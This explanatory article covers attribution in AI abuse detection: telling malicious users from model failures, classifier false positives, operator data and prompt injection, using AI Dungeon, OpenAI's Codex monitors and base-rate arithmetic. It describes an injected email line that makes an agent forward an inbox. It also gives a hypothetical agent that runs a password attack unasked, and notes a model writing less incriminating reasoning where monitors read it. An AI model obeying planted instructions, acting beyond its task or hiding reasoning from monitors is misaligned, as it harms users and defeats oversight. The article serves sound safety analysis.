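# Telling a malicious user from a model failure in AI abuse detection

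## The possible causes of an unsafe output

Companies that run chatbots, image generators and AI agents (systems that act for a user, for instance by browsing the web or running code) forbid some outputs, such as malware or sexual material involving children. An unsafe output is any text, image or agent action that breaks the service's rules, whoever caused it. Services use automated checks to find unsafe outputs because there is too much traffic for staff to read, and they often penalise the account where one appears. But the account holder may not have wanted the output. A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next, and it can produce forbidden material in response to a harmless request.

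The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, treats malicious use and malfunctions as separate categories of risk. Placing a single bad output in one of these categories requires an attribution, a judgement of which party or component caused the output and whether anyone intended it.

### AI Dungeon in 2021

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game that Latitude, a Utah startup, launched in December 2019. The player types an action and a language model writes what happens next, for as long as the player likes. From July 2020 the game ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI was the developer (the company that trains the model), and Latitude was the operator (a business that uses the developer's model to build a product for its own end users).

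In the spring of 2021, a new monitoring system at OpenAI revealed that some AI Dungeon players were typing words that made the game produce stories of sexual encounters involving children, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). OpenAI asked for immediate action. Latitude, the game's developer, later explained on the help page *OpenAI and Filters* that it could either build its own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's, which it thought too strict for a game full of fantasy violence. It built its own, which Utah Business reports went live on 26 April. Players received no notice, and the first version banned people automatically.

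Latitude's first filter caught harmless text and missed material it should have stopped. Players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* described a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle that the filter caught just after a swear word, and a scene in which a mother could not hug her children goodbye. Other players posted screenshots of material the filter had wrongly let through. Each of these warnings and blocks was a flag, an automated signal that a prompt, output or action may break a rule. A flag is not yet a finding about anyone, but the filter treated some flags as findings. Even without a ban, a flag that looked correct to a moderator could lead staff to read the player's other stories.

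Then community members found unsafe text in the data Latitude had used for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to suit a particular product. Latitude removed the text and trained a new model, but then discovered that OpenAI's base model also contained unsafe data. As a result, the game kept adding unsafe content to people's stories, and Latitude admitted that it had banned some players for content they did not write. It said "many players" were not at fault for the offending content, but did not say how many.

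The same filter was therefore catching two different things. The players OpenAI's monitoring had identified were engaged in misuse, which means they deliberately sought an unsafe output. Others had encountered a model failure, an unsafe output that the user neither asked for nor steered the model towards. Their requests were innocent because they weren't trying to get an unsafe output, and a request can be innocent even if its wording looks suspicious. Banning these players was misattribution, which means assigning an output to the wrong cause.

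The design of the game made this mistake easy. To continue a story, the model needs the text so far, which includes its own earlier sentences as well as the player's. A filter that processes the story as a single block of text cannot separate the two. An anonymous commenter beneath Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* claimed that players could be banned automatically for submitting the model's text back to it, as ordinary play required. This is one person's unverified recollection, but it fits what Latitude admitted.

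### Five causes

Behind any given flag there may be one of five causes.

1. A malicious user. Some AI Dungeon players typed what they typed in order to get prohibited stories, and got them.
2. A model failure on an innocent request. Wired reported that players who tried to travel by mounting a dragon found the scene turning sexual. AI Dungeon allowed adult material, so this was merely unwelcome; in a homework helper for children the same reply would be an unsafe output, sitting in the log of a child who had asked about a dragon.
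3. The operator's instructions or fine-tuning. Latitude's unscreened training data is the example. Operators also commonly put standing instructions in front of each conversation, which the user may never see, and a badly written instruction can have the same effect.
4. An injected instruction, meaning text that a third party plants in a web page, file or message and that an AI agent reads and obeys. A user asks for a summary of an email, say, and a hidden line in the email tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.
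5. A classifier that flagged something harmless. A classifier is a model that sorts material into categories, here permitted and forbidden. In a 2026 forum post, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a user described losing an OpenAI account after asking ChatGPT to summarise and sort job applicants' employment histories. The post gives only the user's side.

A misfiring classifier produces a false positive, which is a flag or penalty where the suspected violation did not occur. It is included in this list, even though there is no unsafe output, because the person who opens the case cannot yet distinguish it from the other causes.

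A flag can also have more than one cause. In a 2026 post titled *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, another user suspected that their suspension came from a bot they had built to moderate chats on Discord, a messaging platform. The bot's instructions named the prohibited content so that the model would know what to delete. If the user is right, the flag resulted from both the sensible instructions they gave as the bot's operator and a classifier's error. Nothing in the post confirms this.

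In a long conversation, the most common mixture of user and model causes is probably gradual drift. The reporter for Utah Business began as a princess rescuing her kingdom, with the game's safe mode off, and soon had a story too graphic for the office. According to the same article, a player might prompt the pornographic text, but the model wrote most of it and supplied the detail. For example, a player might write a kiss, and the model, whose training text included plenty of erotica, might continue a little more explicitly than the kiss required. If the player keeps playing, the model's next passage builds on the explicit one. Ten turns later the story may have crossed a line, although neither the player nor the model made it much more explicit in any single turn.

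Such a player did not deliberately seek the result, which rules out misuse. But the player did some of the steering, so it is not a clean model failure either. An enforcement system with only two boxes will put the case in one of them anyway. (Enforcement covers anything done to a user or account after a flag, from a warning or a weaker model to a ban or a report to the authorities.)

### Rule, cause and intent

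An operator can clear up much of the confusion by asking separately whether the output broke a rule, what caused it, and whether anyone intended it, because the answers vary independently.

| Case | Did the output break a rule? | What caused it? | Did anyone intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A player asks for a prohibited story and gets it | Yes | The player's request, and a model that complied | Yes, the player |
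| A harmless story turns into a prohibited one | Yes | The model's training | No |
| An operator fine-tunes on unscreened text | Yes | The operator's data | Usually not |
| An agent forwards an inbox because an email told it to | Yes | A third party's text, and an agent that obeyed | Yes, the third party |
| A player drifts and the model escalates | Yes | Both | Often unclear |
| A filter objects to an old laptop | No | The classifier | No |

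Even in the clearest case of misuse, the model is part of the cause because it could have refused. In the email case, someone did intend harm, but a system that looks for bad intent and penalises the account where the unsafe output appeared will penalise the victim.

Companies do treat these questions as one. OpenAI's help page on account warnings lists "Generating harmful or unsafe content" and attempts to circumvent safety filters as separate reasons for a warning. A user who circumvents a filter generally does so on purpose, but the model is what generates the content. A user who receives the first kind of warning cannot tell from its wording whether OpenAI thinks the user wanted the content or only knows that it appeared.

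Published classifications of AI risk make similar distinctions, though for other purposes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on severe harms from very capable systems, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, and in a mistake it does so unknowingly. "Knowingly" is much broader here than in ordinary speech. It covers any harmful output whose cause lies in the system or its training, including bad training data, so the stories that resulted from Latitude's fine-tuning data would count as misalignment. A joke about death to a user who happens to be at a funeral is a mistake, because nobody had told the system about the funeral.

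Model failure covers both of these. The difference matters to an engineer who has to repair the system, but the user is innocent either way. Injected instructions fit the DeepMind scheme awkwardly because the person with bad intent is not the user. False positives fall outside it because the scheme classifies only harms. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive.

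The AI Risk Repository, a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, comes closer to what an abuse team needs because it records cause and intent in separate fields. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues describe it in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024). They extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks (the count in their 2026 version) and coded those with enough detail. They coded the entity as human, AI or other, and the intent as intentional, unintentional or other. They attributed 42% of the risks to AI and 38% to humans, and classed 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. These percentages describe risks that other writers have listed, so they don't show how often a real flag traces back to a user. The "other" category for entity is more informative, because it contains the risks, about a fifth of the total, whose source was ambiguous or that arose from people and AI together.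 The team acknowledges that choosing between human and AI is a simplification.

*Astra* (2026), a risk framework with much the same fields, makes the choice of entity depend partly on intent. It assigns failures intrinsic to the design to the AI system and harm from intentional human action to the end user, so the drifting player fits neither category.

### Blaming the innocent and excusing the guilty

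An operator that misattributes an unsafe output can punish a user for the model's failure or accept a malicious user's false claim that the model was at fault.

A user wrongly blamed for an unsafe output can lose privacy as well as a subscription. Some of the players who spoke to Vice used AI Dungeon as a kind of therapy, one of them to deal with childhood sexual abuse, and a flag could expose those private stories to a moderator. Automation also repeats mistakes very quickly. Washenko (2026) reported in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* that the bug, which was unrelated to AI outputs, may have caused around 8,200 erroneous bans. Milder mistakes are common enough that users adapt to them. Lan Gao and other University of Chicago researchers found that people generally thought generative AI tools blocked obviously malicious content well, but that the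 tools often blocked innocent creative work too and could treat identical requests differently.

The opposite error, blaming the model for content the user sought, is less visible because the users who benefit from it don't complain. Once Latitude had admitted that its models contained unsafe data, "the AI wrote it" became a plausible defence for every banned player. It was true for some but, given what OpenAI's monitoring had found, presumably false for others. Believing them all would have restored access to people who were using the game to produce sexual stories about children.

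Reducing one error tends to increase the other because malicious and innocent users can produce similar evidence. Suppose an operator uses an intent classifier, which estimates from the available text or account data whether a user wants a prohibited result, and penalises everyone who scores above some threshold. No threshold separates the two groups cleanly, because some innocent users write things that look bad and some malicious users are careful.

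In a hypothetical example, 1,000 users have unsafe outputs on their accounts, which 600 of them sought and 400 did not. At a low threshold, the operator penalises 90% of the first group and 20% of the second, so it punishes 80 innocent users and misses 60 guilty ones. At a higher threshold, it penalises 60% and 5%, which reduces the number of innocent users punished to 20 but raises the number of guilty users missed to 240.

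The threshold for penalizing a user depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the user sought the output, B the harm of blaming an innocent user, and E the harm of excusing a guilty one. A penalty has the lower expected harm when p × E is greater than (1 − p) × B, which means p is greater than B / (B + E). The threshold is therefore 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 90% if blaming an innocent user is nine times worse. It also changes with the penalty, since a mistaken warning does much less damage than a mistaken report to the police.

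Better evidence can reduce both errors at once, but only if it distinguishes the groups. Banning AI Dungeon players only for words they had typed themselves would have protected the people Latitude wrongly banned, but it would also have excused anyone who learned to hint and let the model fill in the rest. An operator can instead block the output and leave the account alone, which requires answering only the first question, whether the output broke a rule. AI Dungeon eventually did this for private play. Its *How does content moderation work?* explains that players face no consequences when their stories run into the model's limits. AI Dungeon thus accepted that a player who keeps trying for a prohibited story in private will keep the account.

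## How pipelines turn a flag into a finding against a user

The large AI companies block unsafe outputs and also count flags against accounts. They restrict or close an account that collects enough flags. This in effect holds the user responsible for the outputs, whether or not anyone checked who caused them.

Suppose a web developer asks a coding agent to find out why a login page is rejecting valid customers. The agent reads the code, finds nothing wrong, then writes and runs a script that tries thousands of common passwords on the live site. This is a model failure, because the developer wanted a bug fixed. What happens to the developer depends on how much of this context is still on record after the service's checks. Companies arrange these checks differently and some skip a few, but the sequence below is typical.

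### One exchange, step by step

The service first runs a classifier over the prompt, and the developer's request passes. This is the cleanest evidence about the user that the service will get, because a first prompt contains only the user's words and perhaps some standing instructions from an operator. Later prompts also include the model's earlier replies, as AI Dungeon's did. But a service that stores flags and discards passes will have no record that this prompt passed, which is the best clue that the problem began in the reply.

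Next, a check on the output flags the password script. A classifier that reads only the reply does not have the developer's request. One that reads the whole exchange does, but it may return a single category for all of it, such as credential theft, which doesn't show who raised the subject. With agents, a web page or file that the agent read may also have contained an injected instruction, which a check limited to prompts and replies would miss.

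The service can then withhold the reply, stop the agent, or reroute the request to a weaker model. Any of these limits the harm, whoever caused it. But blocking also hides the evidence from the person best placed to explain it. In June 2026 OpenAI was showing some users the notice "This content can't be shown". A developer who sees only that notice doesn't know that the agent wrote a password attack, so they can't point out in an appeal that nobody asked for one. Rerouting also makes the record harder to interpret, because two models have now contributed to the session and an investigator needs to know which wrote what.

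Attributing the script later depends on the log. An investigator would want it to include the author of each passage, the result of each check, the model version, the operator's instructions and whatever the agent read. Companies can't always keep all this. Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, which stop OpenAI from storing their prompts and outputs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, the company therefore can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. Some requests through the API (the interface that connects other companies' software to the model) also lack an identifier linking them to the rest of their conversation, so OpenAI's monitor can't reconstruct the sequence of events.

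The pipeline then adds the flag to a tally for the account, which may hold little more than a category, a date and a severity score. Once the tally passes a threshold, a model or a person reviews the account. On Azure OpenAI, a service that sells businesses access to OpenAI's models, authorised Microsoft employees confirm or correct the automated classification, except for customers Microsoft has approved for modified monitoring. Microsoft emails the customer after confirming that abusive behaviour has reached a threshold. A reviewer who confirms a classification has established that the text is, say, a password attack, but not whether the developer wanted one. Guidelines about categories of content may give the reviewer no reason to consider what the developer wanted.

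Enforcement is the last step. If the developer's record now reads "credential attack, high severity", the description is accurate, but whoever acts on it will probably picture an attacker rather than someone who wanted help with a login page.

### What companies say they count

According to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, the company's systems may detect "prompts or outputs" that conflict with its guidelines. Under this wording, an output alone is enough, so the developer could receive a warning for the password script even though nothing was wrong with the request. OpenAI describes a warning as a notice, but adds that continued violations may lead to permanent deactivation. It advises users to avoid prompts that may result in disallowed content, which is little help to someone who made an innocent request and can't predict how the model will respond. If the developer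 asks a similar question next week and the agent misbehaves again, the developer will appear from the record to have ignored a warning.

The same page explains how to appeal. OpenAI asks for any relevant context, the dates of a suspected compromise, and the details of any unauthorised card charges. The last two cover users whose accounts were hijacked. A user whose session went wrong because of the model has to explain this under "context", possibly without having seen the output.

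Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses narrower wording. It warns users if it believes "their prompts" are violating its policy. Taken literally, this protects users when a reply contains a violation they didn't ask for, since that doesn't make the prompt a violation. However, the wording doesn't specify what evidence Anthropic relies on, so a flagged reply could still count against the user indirectly, by persuading Anthropic that the prompt was bad.

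For API customers, Anthropic links warnings to "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior across their entire API account". This wording doesn't mention prompts, and the account may belong to an operator with thousands of end users. A badly written standing instruction could produce enough violations to pass the threshold even if all those users were innocent. The threshold's effect also depends on how Anthropic calculates it, which its help page does not explain. If the threshold is a number of violations, a large operator will reach it sooner than a small one with equally well-behaved users. If it is a percentage of traffic, one persistent attacker can go unnoticed among a large operator's customers.

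Companies across the industry commonly treat prompts and outputs as one thing. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the policies of 14 text and image generators, collected in late 2024. The policies typically used the word "content" for both user inputs and tool outputs, and 12 of the 14 made users liable for both. Yet the researchers note that users have limited control over a generator's randomness and may unintentionally get undesired output. Only three of the tools' policies mentioned warnings to users, and only five clearly described a way to appeal short of legal action.

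A lawyer has good reason to define content broadly, because the company doesn't want to be liable for what its customers do with an image. But the same definition causes problems when an abuse team uses it for its counts. On Azure, Microsoft looks for patterns such as the frequency and severity of harmful content in a customer's prompts and completions (the model's outputs). Suppose two customers have 40 flags each, one because its users sent 40 vile prompts that the model refused, and the other because the model gave vile answers to 40 harmless prompts. A combined count gives both customers the same score, though the first has malicious users and the second has a defective product.

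### Codex in February 2026 and since

OpenAI has published more than most companies about how its pipeline works, particularly for Codex, its coding agent. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning that the model might automate serious attacks or the discovery of exploitable flaws. OpenAI wasn't certain the model had reached that level but applied the safeguards for it as a precaution. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced the safeguards, acknowledged that intent is hard to judge because a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from someone who wants to repair the code or break into it.

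OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier monitor. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, with its threshold set to catch at least 90% of it. A slower reasoning model then places that material in a taxonomy. Low-risk dual-use work covers ordinary security tasks that could conceivably help an attacker. High-risk dual-use work includes complex exploitation techniques and large-scale scanning. Harmful actions include stealing credentials or deploying malware on other people's systems.

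OpenAI defines all three categories in terms of "requests or assistance", so a user who asks for malware and a model that produces it unasked fall into the same category. This makes sense for deciding what to block, since the malware is equally dangerous either way. But OpenAI also describes the monitor as a system for detecting high-risk users, and it draws its evidence about them from prompts, outputs and tool calls (the commands an agent issues to other software).

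OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately hard examples, including attacks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high and low risk. Cybersecurity experts labelled each one by hand. OpenAI reports the following results.

| Material | Recall: share of risky items the monitor caught | Precision: share of flagged items that were risky |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
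| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four of the responses that the monitor flagged in this test did not belong in the forbidden categories. OpenAI had chosen to accept many false positives to miss fewer risky responses. The figures come from a difficult test set and don't give the error rate in ordinary traffic, which might be higher or lower. They also measure only whether the monitor agreed with the experts about the content. Even among the 24% of flagged responses that were truly risky, some could be responses that a user never requested. A strike based on a flagged response can therefore punish a user for content that wasn't forbidden or that they didn't ask for. The monitor also missed more than a fifth of the risky prompts, so a prompt that passes the check is only modest evidence that the user was innocent.

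In response to flags, OpenAI sent some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and recorded strikes against accounts. Flagged sessions received further automated analysis and, in certain high-risk cases, human review. OpenAI could then warn the user, restrict access to its most capable cyber models, or suspend or ban the account. Users who often relied on high-risk dual-use functions had to verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber to keep using them. OpenAI called account-level enforcement "a relatively coarse-grained tool" and expected the monitor to flag valuable work.

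According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan's unofficial guide to the tool, the weaker model was GPT-5.2, and after repeated flags OpenAI could reroute every request from the account until the user obtained trusted access or the restriction lapsed. Vaughan cites a user who reported being flagged in April 2026 while reorganising a program's visual interface, without any security-related prompt. In *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, Vaughan (2026) adds that routine defensive chores, such as reviewing how a project stores its passwords and keys, had also set off the classifier.

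By June 2026 OpenAI had introduced extra safety checks for some requests to GPT-5.6. An OpenAI help article from that month listed two triggers: the content of the current request or response, and a high volume of recent requests that automated systems had identified as potentially risky. When the volume was high enough, OpenAI might temporarily check every request on the account, including those unrelated to security or biology. New risky activity could extend this period. OpenAI planned to share the status between Codex and ChatGPT, so repeated flags in a coding session could slow down an unrelated ChatGPT conversation.

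The article also told users that a notice did not by itself mean OpenAI had found a violation. This correctly separates a flag from a finding, though the account was already being treated differently because of its flags. OpenAI's July revision, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, kept the reassurance but dropped the explanation of account-level checks, so users could no longer learn from it that their earlier requests might be the reason for a delay.

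OpenAI made the most useful change for attribution in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra with separate monitors for malicious use and for unauthorised action by the model. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes these as two ways such a model could do serious cyber damage. The new misalignment monitor reads the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before and between actions), its actions and the conversation, looking for signs that the model is going beyond what the user intended.

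In the login example, this monitor is the most likely to identify the cause correctly. The agent might note in its reasoning that the developer only wants a bug fixed, then plan to try passwords anyway. If the monitor catches a potentially serious case, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products the user then sees an explanation, reviews what the agent did and decides whether to let it continue. This lets the user disown the action soon after it happens, which is far better than doing so from memory in an appeal weeks later.

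The misalignment monitor runs alongside the agent, so the script might try many passwords before the monitor stops it. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, which weakens the evidence the monitor depends on. The misuse monitor still runs separately, so the password script could trigger both, one for an attack and the other for an agent exceeding its instructions. OpenAI's account of enforcement in the same system card doesn't mention the misalignment monitor, so it is unclear whether a finding that the model acted unasked would remove the misuse flag from the developer's record.

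OpenAI now makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk, and has its monitors take in more context for those accounts. The added context should help with attribution, but closer checking also gives a classifier more chances to make mistakes. An innocent account with a few false flags may therefore get more of them faster than an unflagged account doing identical work. Unless OpenAI allows for this when it compares accounts, the extra flags will look like confirmation of the first ones.

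Rerouting also continues. OpenAI tells users on a November 2026 troubleshooting page that they may see an error or a message about a fallback model even after gaining trusted access. The trusted access programme is now called Daybreak, and individual applicants need a hardware security key as well as an identity check.

### When the account belongs to an operator

On OpenAI's API, the account holder, or operator, is often a business, and the person typing is one of its customers. Unless the operator provides more information, OpenAI sees only that the prohibited material came through the operator's account. The operator can attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, to every request. OpenAI recommends creating the code by hashing the user's email address or internal user name, which scrambles it so that the code doesn't reveal who the person is.

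According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily cut off an operator's whole organisation if suspicious cyber activity passes certain thresholds and the operator hasn't implemented identifiers for its end users. If the operator has implemented them, OpenAI may instead cut off the particular end user, after human review and warnings. If one of an operator's 5,000 customers is trying to write malware, identifiers could keep the other 4,999 from losing access.

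A related guide to OpenAI's checks, which currently focus on biological and chemical hazards, describes a harsher version. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high-risk thresholds receives an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. Where OpenAI has high confidence that an end user has violated its rules, it blocks that user's identifier completely, and it says it cannot currently unblock identifiers. It also asks operators to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. An operator that thinks OpenAI has blocked an innocent customer therefore has no obvious remedy, because the old identifier will not work and issuing a new one looks just like the evasion the operator is supposed to prevent. Even with identifiers in place, the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

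Identifiers could do more for attribution than these uses suggest. Suppose a tutoring company's standing instruction leads the model to produce unsafe chemistry answers. The flags will be spread over many students, one or two for each, who have nothing in common except the product. If a single student were probing for dangerous recipes, most of the flags would carry that student's identifier. Checking which pattern the flags fit is easy and would often show whether to investigate the operator or the user. A pipeline that uses identifiers only to decide whom to block will never make this check and will handle each student as a separate case.

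An identifier also shows only whose session produced the flag. OpenAI notes that identifiers don't carry over between its APIs or sessions, so the operator has to send the same value in each one. If an operator mistakenly sends one default value for everyone, all its customers' flags will be recorded under the same identifier.

Microsoft leaves more of the decision to the operator. Its Azure system uses the "user" field that operators send with their requests. Microsoft explains that if the system flags any of a user's content as harmful, it considers this together with the user's request behaviour to judge whether the person is potentially abusive. Microsoft then sends the operator a list of such users. This has some merit because the operator knows its own hidden instructions and what its customers normally do. However, the list is headed "potentially abusive users", and an operator in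 a hurry may accept that label without checking it.

### Design faults that cause misattribution

Four faults do much of the damage, and an operator can find them by looking at what its own systems store.

The most basic way a pipeline turns a flag into a finding against a user is to store a single "unsafe" label for the whole exchange. Nobody can later tell from that label whether the user asked for malware or received it unasked. Storing separate labels for the prompt and the reply takes almost no extra effort and considerably narrows the possible explanations.

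| Prompt check | Output check | What might have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | The user asked and the model complied, or both checks misread harmless work |
| Flag | No flag | The model refused a bad request, or the prompt only looked bad |
| No flag | Flag | The model failed on an innocent request, a third party's text steered it, the user hinted successfully, or a check made a mistake |

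The bottom row includes both the developer with the login page and the malicious user who has learned to word things carefully. A reviewer can use the row to choose where to look, but should not use it to decide the case.

The next fault is to store a flag on an output as though it described the user. Engineers attach flags to accounts because the account number is a convenient way to organise a database. Later someone builds a dashboard that adds up the flags and labels the total "violations by user", so users are accused because of how the flags were filed. Engineers could avoid this by recording each flag as an event of undetermined cause until somebody reviews it, and they could still search by account number.

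Counting flags can be misleading in long sessions because one unsafe reply can be flagged many times. If the model writes something unsafe on turn 5 of a 30-turn conversation, and the classifier rereads the entire text at every turn, it may flag every turn from 5 to 30. That produces 26 flags, 25 of them on turns where nothing new went wrong.

Long agent tasks can also accumulate false flags, even when each check covers only new material. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless items and an account receives a penalty after three flags. A user who sends ten messages has about a one in 70,000 chance of reaching three by accident, while an agent that takes 400 actions has about a 32% chance. These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice they cluster, because a project that triggers one false flag will tend to trigger more, so most sessions would have none and a few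 would have dozens. OpenAI warns that its systems may interrupt legitimate long-running agent tasks. Counting separate incidents instead of individual flags, and comparing each account with others that have done a similar amount of work, would remove much of the distortion.

Finally, a reviewer may see only an excerpt. Suppose the user writes "yes, carry on" on turn 30 and the model produces something prohibited. In an excerpt that begins at turn 30, the user appears to have approved it. The earlier turns might show that the user was agreeing to a harmless plan which the model then abandoned, or that the user had been pushing towards this result for half an hour. Microsoft says its Azure reviewers assess "the flagged content". For ChatGPT, OpenAI reserves deeper investigation, with additional context and expertise, for a limited subset of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm.

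Privacy is a good reason for companies to show reviewers less. AI Dungeon's players objected strongly to moderators reading their private stories, and a full transcript may contain much that is unrelated to the flag. A reasonable compromise is to start the excerpt where the prohibited subject first appears and label each passage as the user's, the model's or a third party's. The reviewer can then see who introduced the subject, and can ask for earlier turns if that isn't clear.

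## Estimating how many unsafe outputs come from innocent requests

Before opening a flagged conversation, a reviewer can already know something about it from the base rate, which is how common a given kind of case is in all traffic. If nine in ten flags on a service are classifier errors, the reviewer needs strong evidence to conclude that the next one is misuse. A reviewer who doesn't know the base rate may rely on the classifier's accuracy instead, which can be badly misleading.

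### An invented day of traffic

Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day. In 10,000 of them, the user seeks prohibited content, and the model complies 2% of the time, which gives 200 unsafe outputs. The model also produces an unsafe output in one in a million of the remaining, innocent conversations, which adds about 100. An output classifier catches 90% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless ones.

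The classifier therefore flags 180 cases of successful misuse and 90 model failures. It also wrongly flags about 1,000 of the nearly 100 million harmless conversations, or one in 100,000. Of the 1,270 flags, 14% are successful misuse, 7% are model failures and 79% are classifier errors. Most flags are wrong despite the low error rate because there are so many harmless conversations.

Now suppose a reviewer reads each flagged output and discards the harmless ones. That leaves 270 unsafe outputs, of which 180 (67%) are misuse and 90 (33%) are model failures. A company that penalised every account with a confirmed unsafe output would punish an innocent user a third of the time. The 67% is also well below the 90% threshold that applies when blaming an innocent user is nine times as bad as missing a malicious one.

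Let M be the number of conversations in which the user seeks prohibited content, c the rate at which the model complies, N the number of innocent conversations, and f the rate at which the model fails on them. The probability that the user sought a confirmed unsafe output is Mc / (Mc + Nf). The classifier's accuracy doesn't affect this probability, provided it catches both kinds of unsafe output equally well.

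The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Misuse flags | Model failure flags | Classifier errors | Misuse as a share of all flags | Misuse as a share of confirmed unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 90 | 1,000 | 14% | 67% |
| 100,000 conversations seek prohibited content | 1,800 | 90 | 1,000 | 62% | 95% |
| The model complies 0.2% of the time | 18 | 90 | 1,000 | 2% | 17% |
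| The model fails on one innocent request in 100,000 | 180 | 900 | 1,000 | 9% | 17% |
| The classifier catches 99% of unsafe outputs | 198 | 99 | 1,000 | 15% | 67% |
| The classifier wrongly flags one harmless output in a million | 180 | 90 | 100 | 49% | 67% |

The amount of successful misuse affects the estimate most, and an operator has little control over how many people attempt it. For anyone reviewing the raw queue, the classifier's false positive rate is the next biggest factor, and an operator can improve it. Catching more unsafe outputs barely changes the mix. Once a reviewer has confirmed that an output is unsafe, the chance that it came from an innocent request depends only on how common innocent failures are relative to successful misuse.

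When a developer trains a model to refuse malicious requests better, the unsafe outputs that remain are more likely to be model failures. In the row with the lower compliance rate, misuse accounts for 17% of confirmed cases, down from 67%. An abuse team that kept blaming users as it did with the old model would be wrong about most of them.

### Images from harmless prompts

The one-in-a-million failure rate is invented, and published tests of image generators have found much higher rates. In *InGuard*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five current open-weight generators (models whose files anyone can download) without guardrails. The Alibaba team used a model to turn real images into 10,000 text prompts, then rewrote some of them to include cartoon characters. Each generator produced one image per prompt, and another model labelled the results.

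Depending on the generator, 0.12% to 0.53% of the 7,600 prompts that didn't ask for pornography produced a pornographic image, and 0.42% to 3.20% of the 7,896 prompts that didn't ask for gore produced a gory one. Even the lowest of these rates is more than a thousand times the rate in the invented example.

Some of the prompts were borderline, however. The "non-gore" group could include a fight in which nobody is described as hurt, but the labelling rules counted any visible blood as gore. The "non-pornographic" group could include requests for swimwear or gore. Wang and colleagues checked about 1,000 images by hand and found the labels more than 98% accurate, but even a 0.5% error rate could account for most of the pornographic images counted here.

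Prompts that did ask for pornography are a more useful comparison. They produced it between 31% and 77% of the time, or roughly 120 to 430 times as often as the other prompts on the same generator. Even so, if fewer than about one request in 430 sought pornography, innocent requests would produce most of the pornographic images on all five generators. Filtering prompts before they reach the generator would raise the innocent share further, because the filter would stop many of the explicit requests and few of the innocent ones.

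In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator several times on collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images, from 0% to 9.6%. They then gave each version 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts written to elicit unsafe images. With safe prompts, about 1% of the images were unsafe, whatever the training data contained. The adversarial prompts accounted for the differences between versions. At full scale, the share of unsafe images across all prompts rose from 16.6% with no unsafe training images to 26.4% with the most.

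This seems to conflict with AI Dungeon, where unsafe training data did affect innocent players. But 1% of 1,000 prompts is only about ten images, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between versions. AI Dungeon's model also continued long stories, so it had many more chances to go wrong than a model generating a single picture. Friedrich and colleagues separately found that, across 17 open-weight generators released between 2022 and early 2026, safety fell by about six percentage points a year. They used the same mostly adversarial prompts, so this is evidence that newer generators are easier to misuse, but only weak evidence about innocent requests.

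### Text from harmless prompts

Researchers have studied the problem longer in text. In 2020 Gehman and colleagues published RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web, and showed that models of the time sometimes continued harmless openings with abuse. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated this kind of test on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and found that 4.2% of its continuations were toxic.

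Newer models produce toxic text less often. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) tested OLMo, a recent open model, on a sample from the 2020 collection and found that 0.6% of its responses were toxic. The collection includes prompts known to provoke toxicity, so the rate on the harmless ones was presumably lower. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports rates below 5% for some models on non-toxic prompts and above 98% for some on toxic ones. Toxicity is only a rough stand-in for unsafe output, because an insult can be toxic without breaking a chatbot's rules.

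OpenAI published figures from real traffic in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a model to grade ChatGPT's replies to users. For GPT-5.4, a model from early 2026, they report the following rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category of disallowed content | Replies per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 63.4 |
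| Hate | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 |

These rates cover all requests, and Williams and colleagues don't separate them by whether the user asked for the material, so an abuse team can't use them to calculate how often innocent requests lead to unsafe replies. If only 1% of the sexual replies came from innocent requests, the model would fail about 11 times per million replies in that category alone, whereas the invented example assumed one failure per million conversations across all categories.

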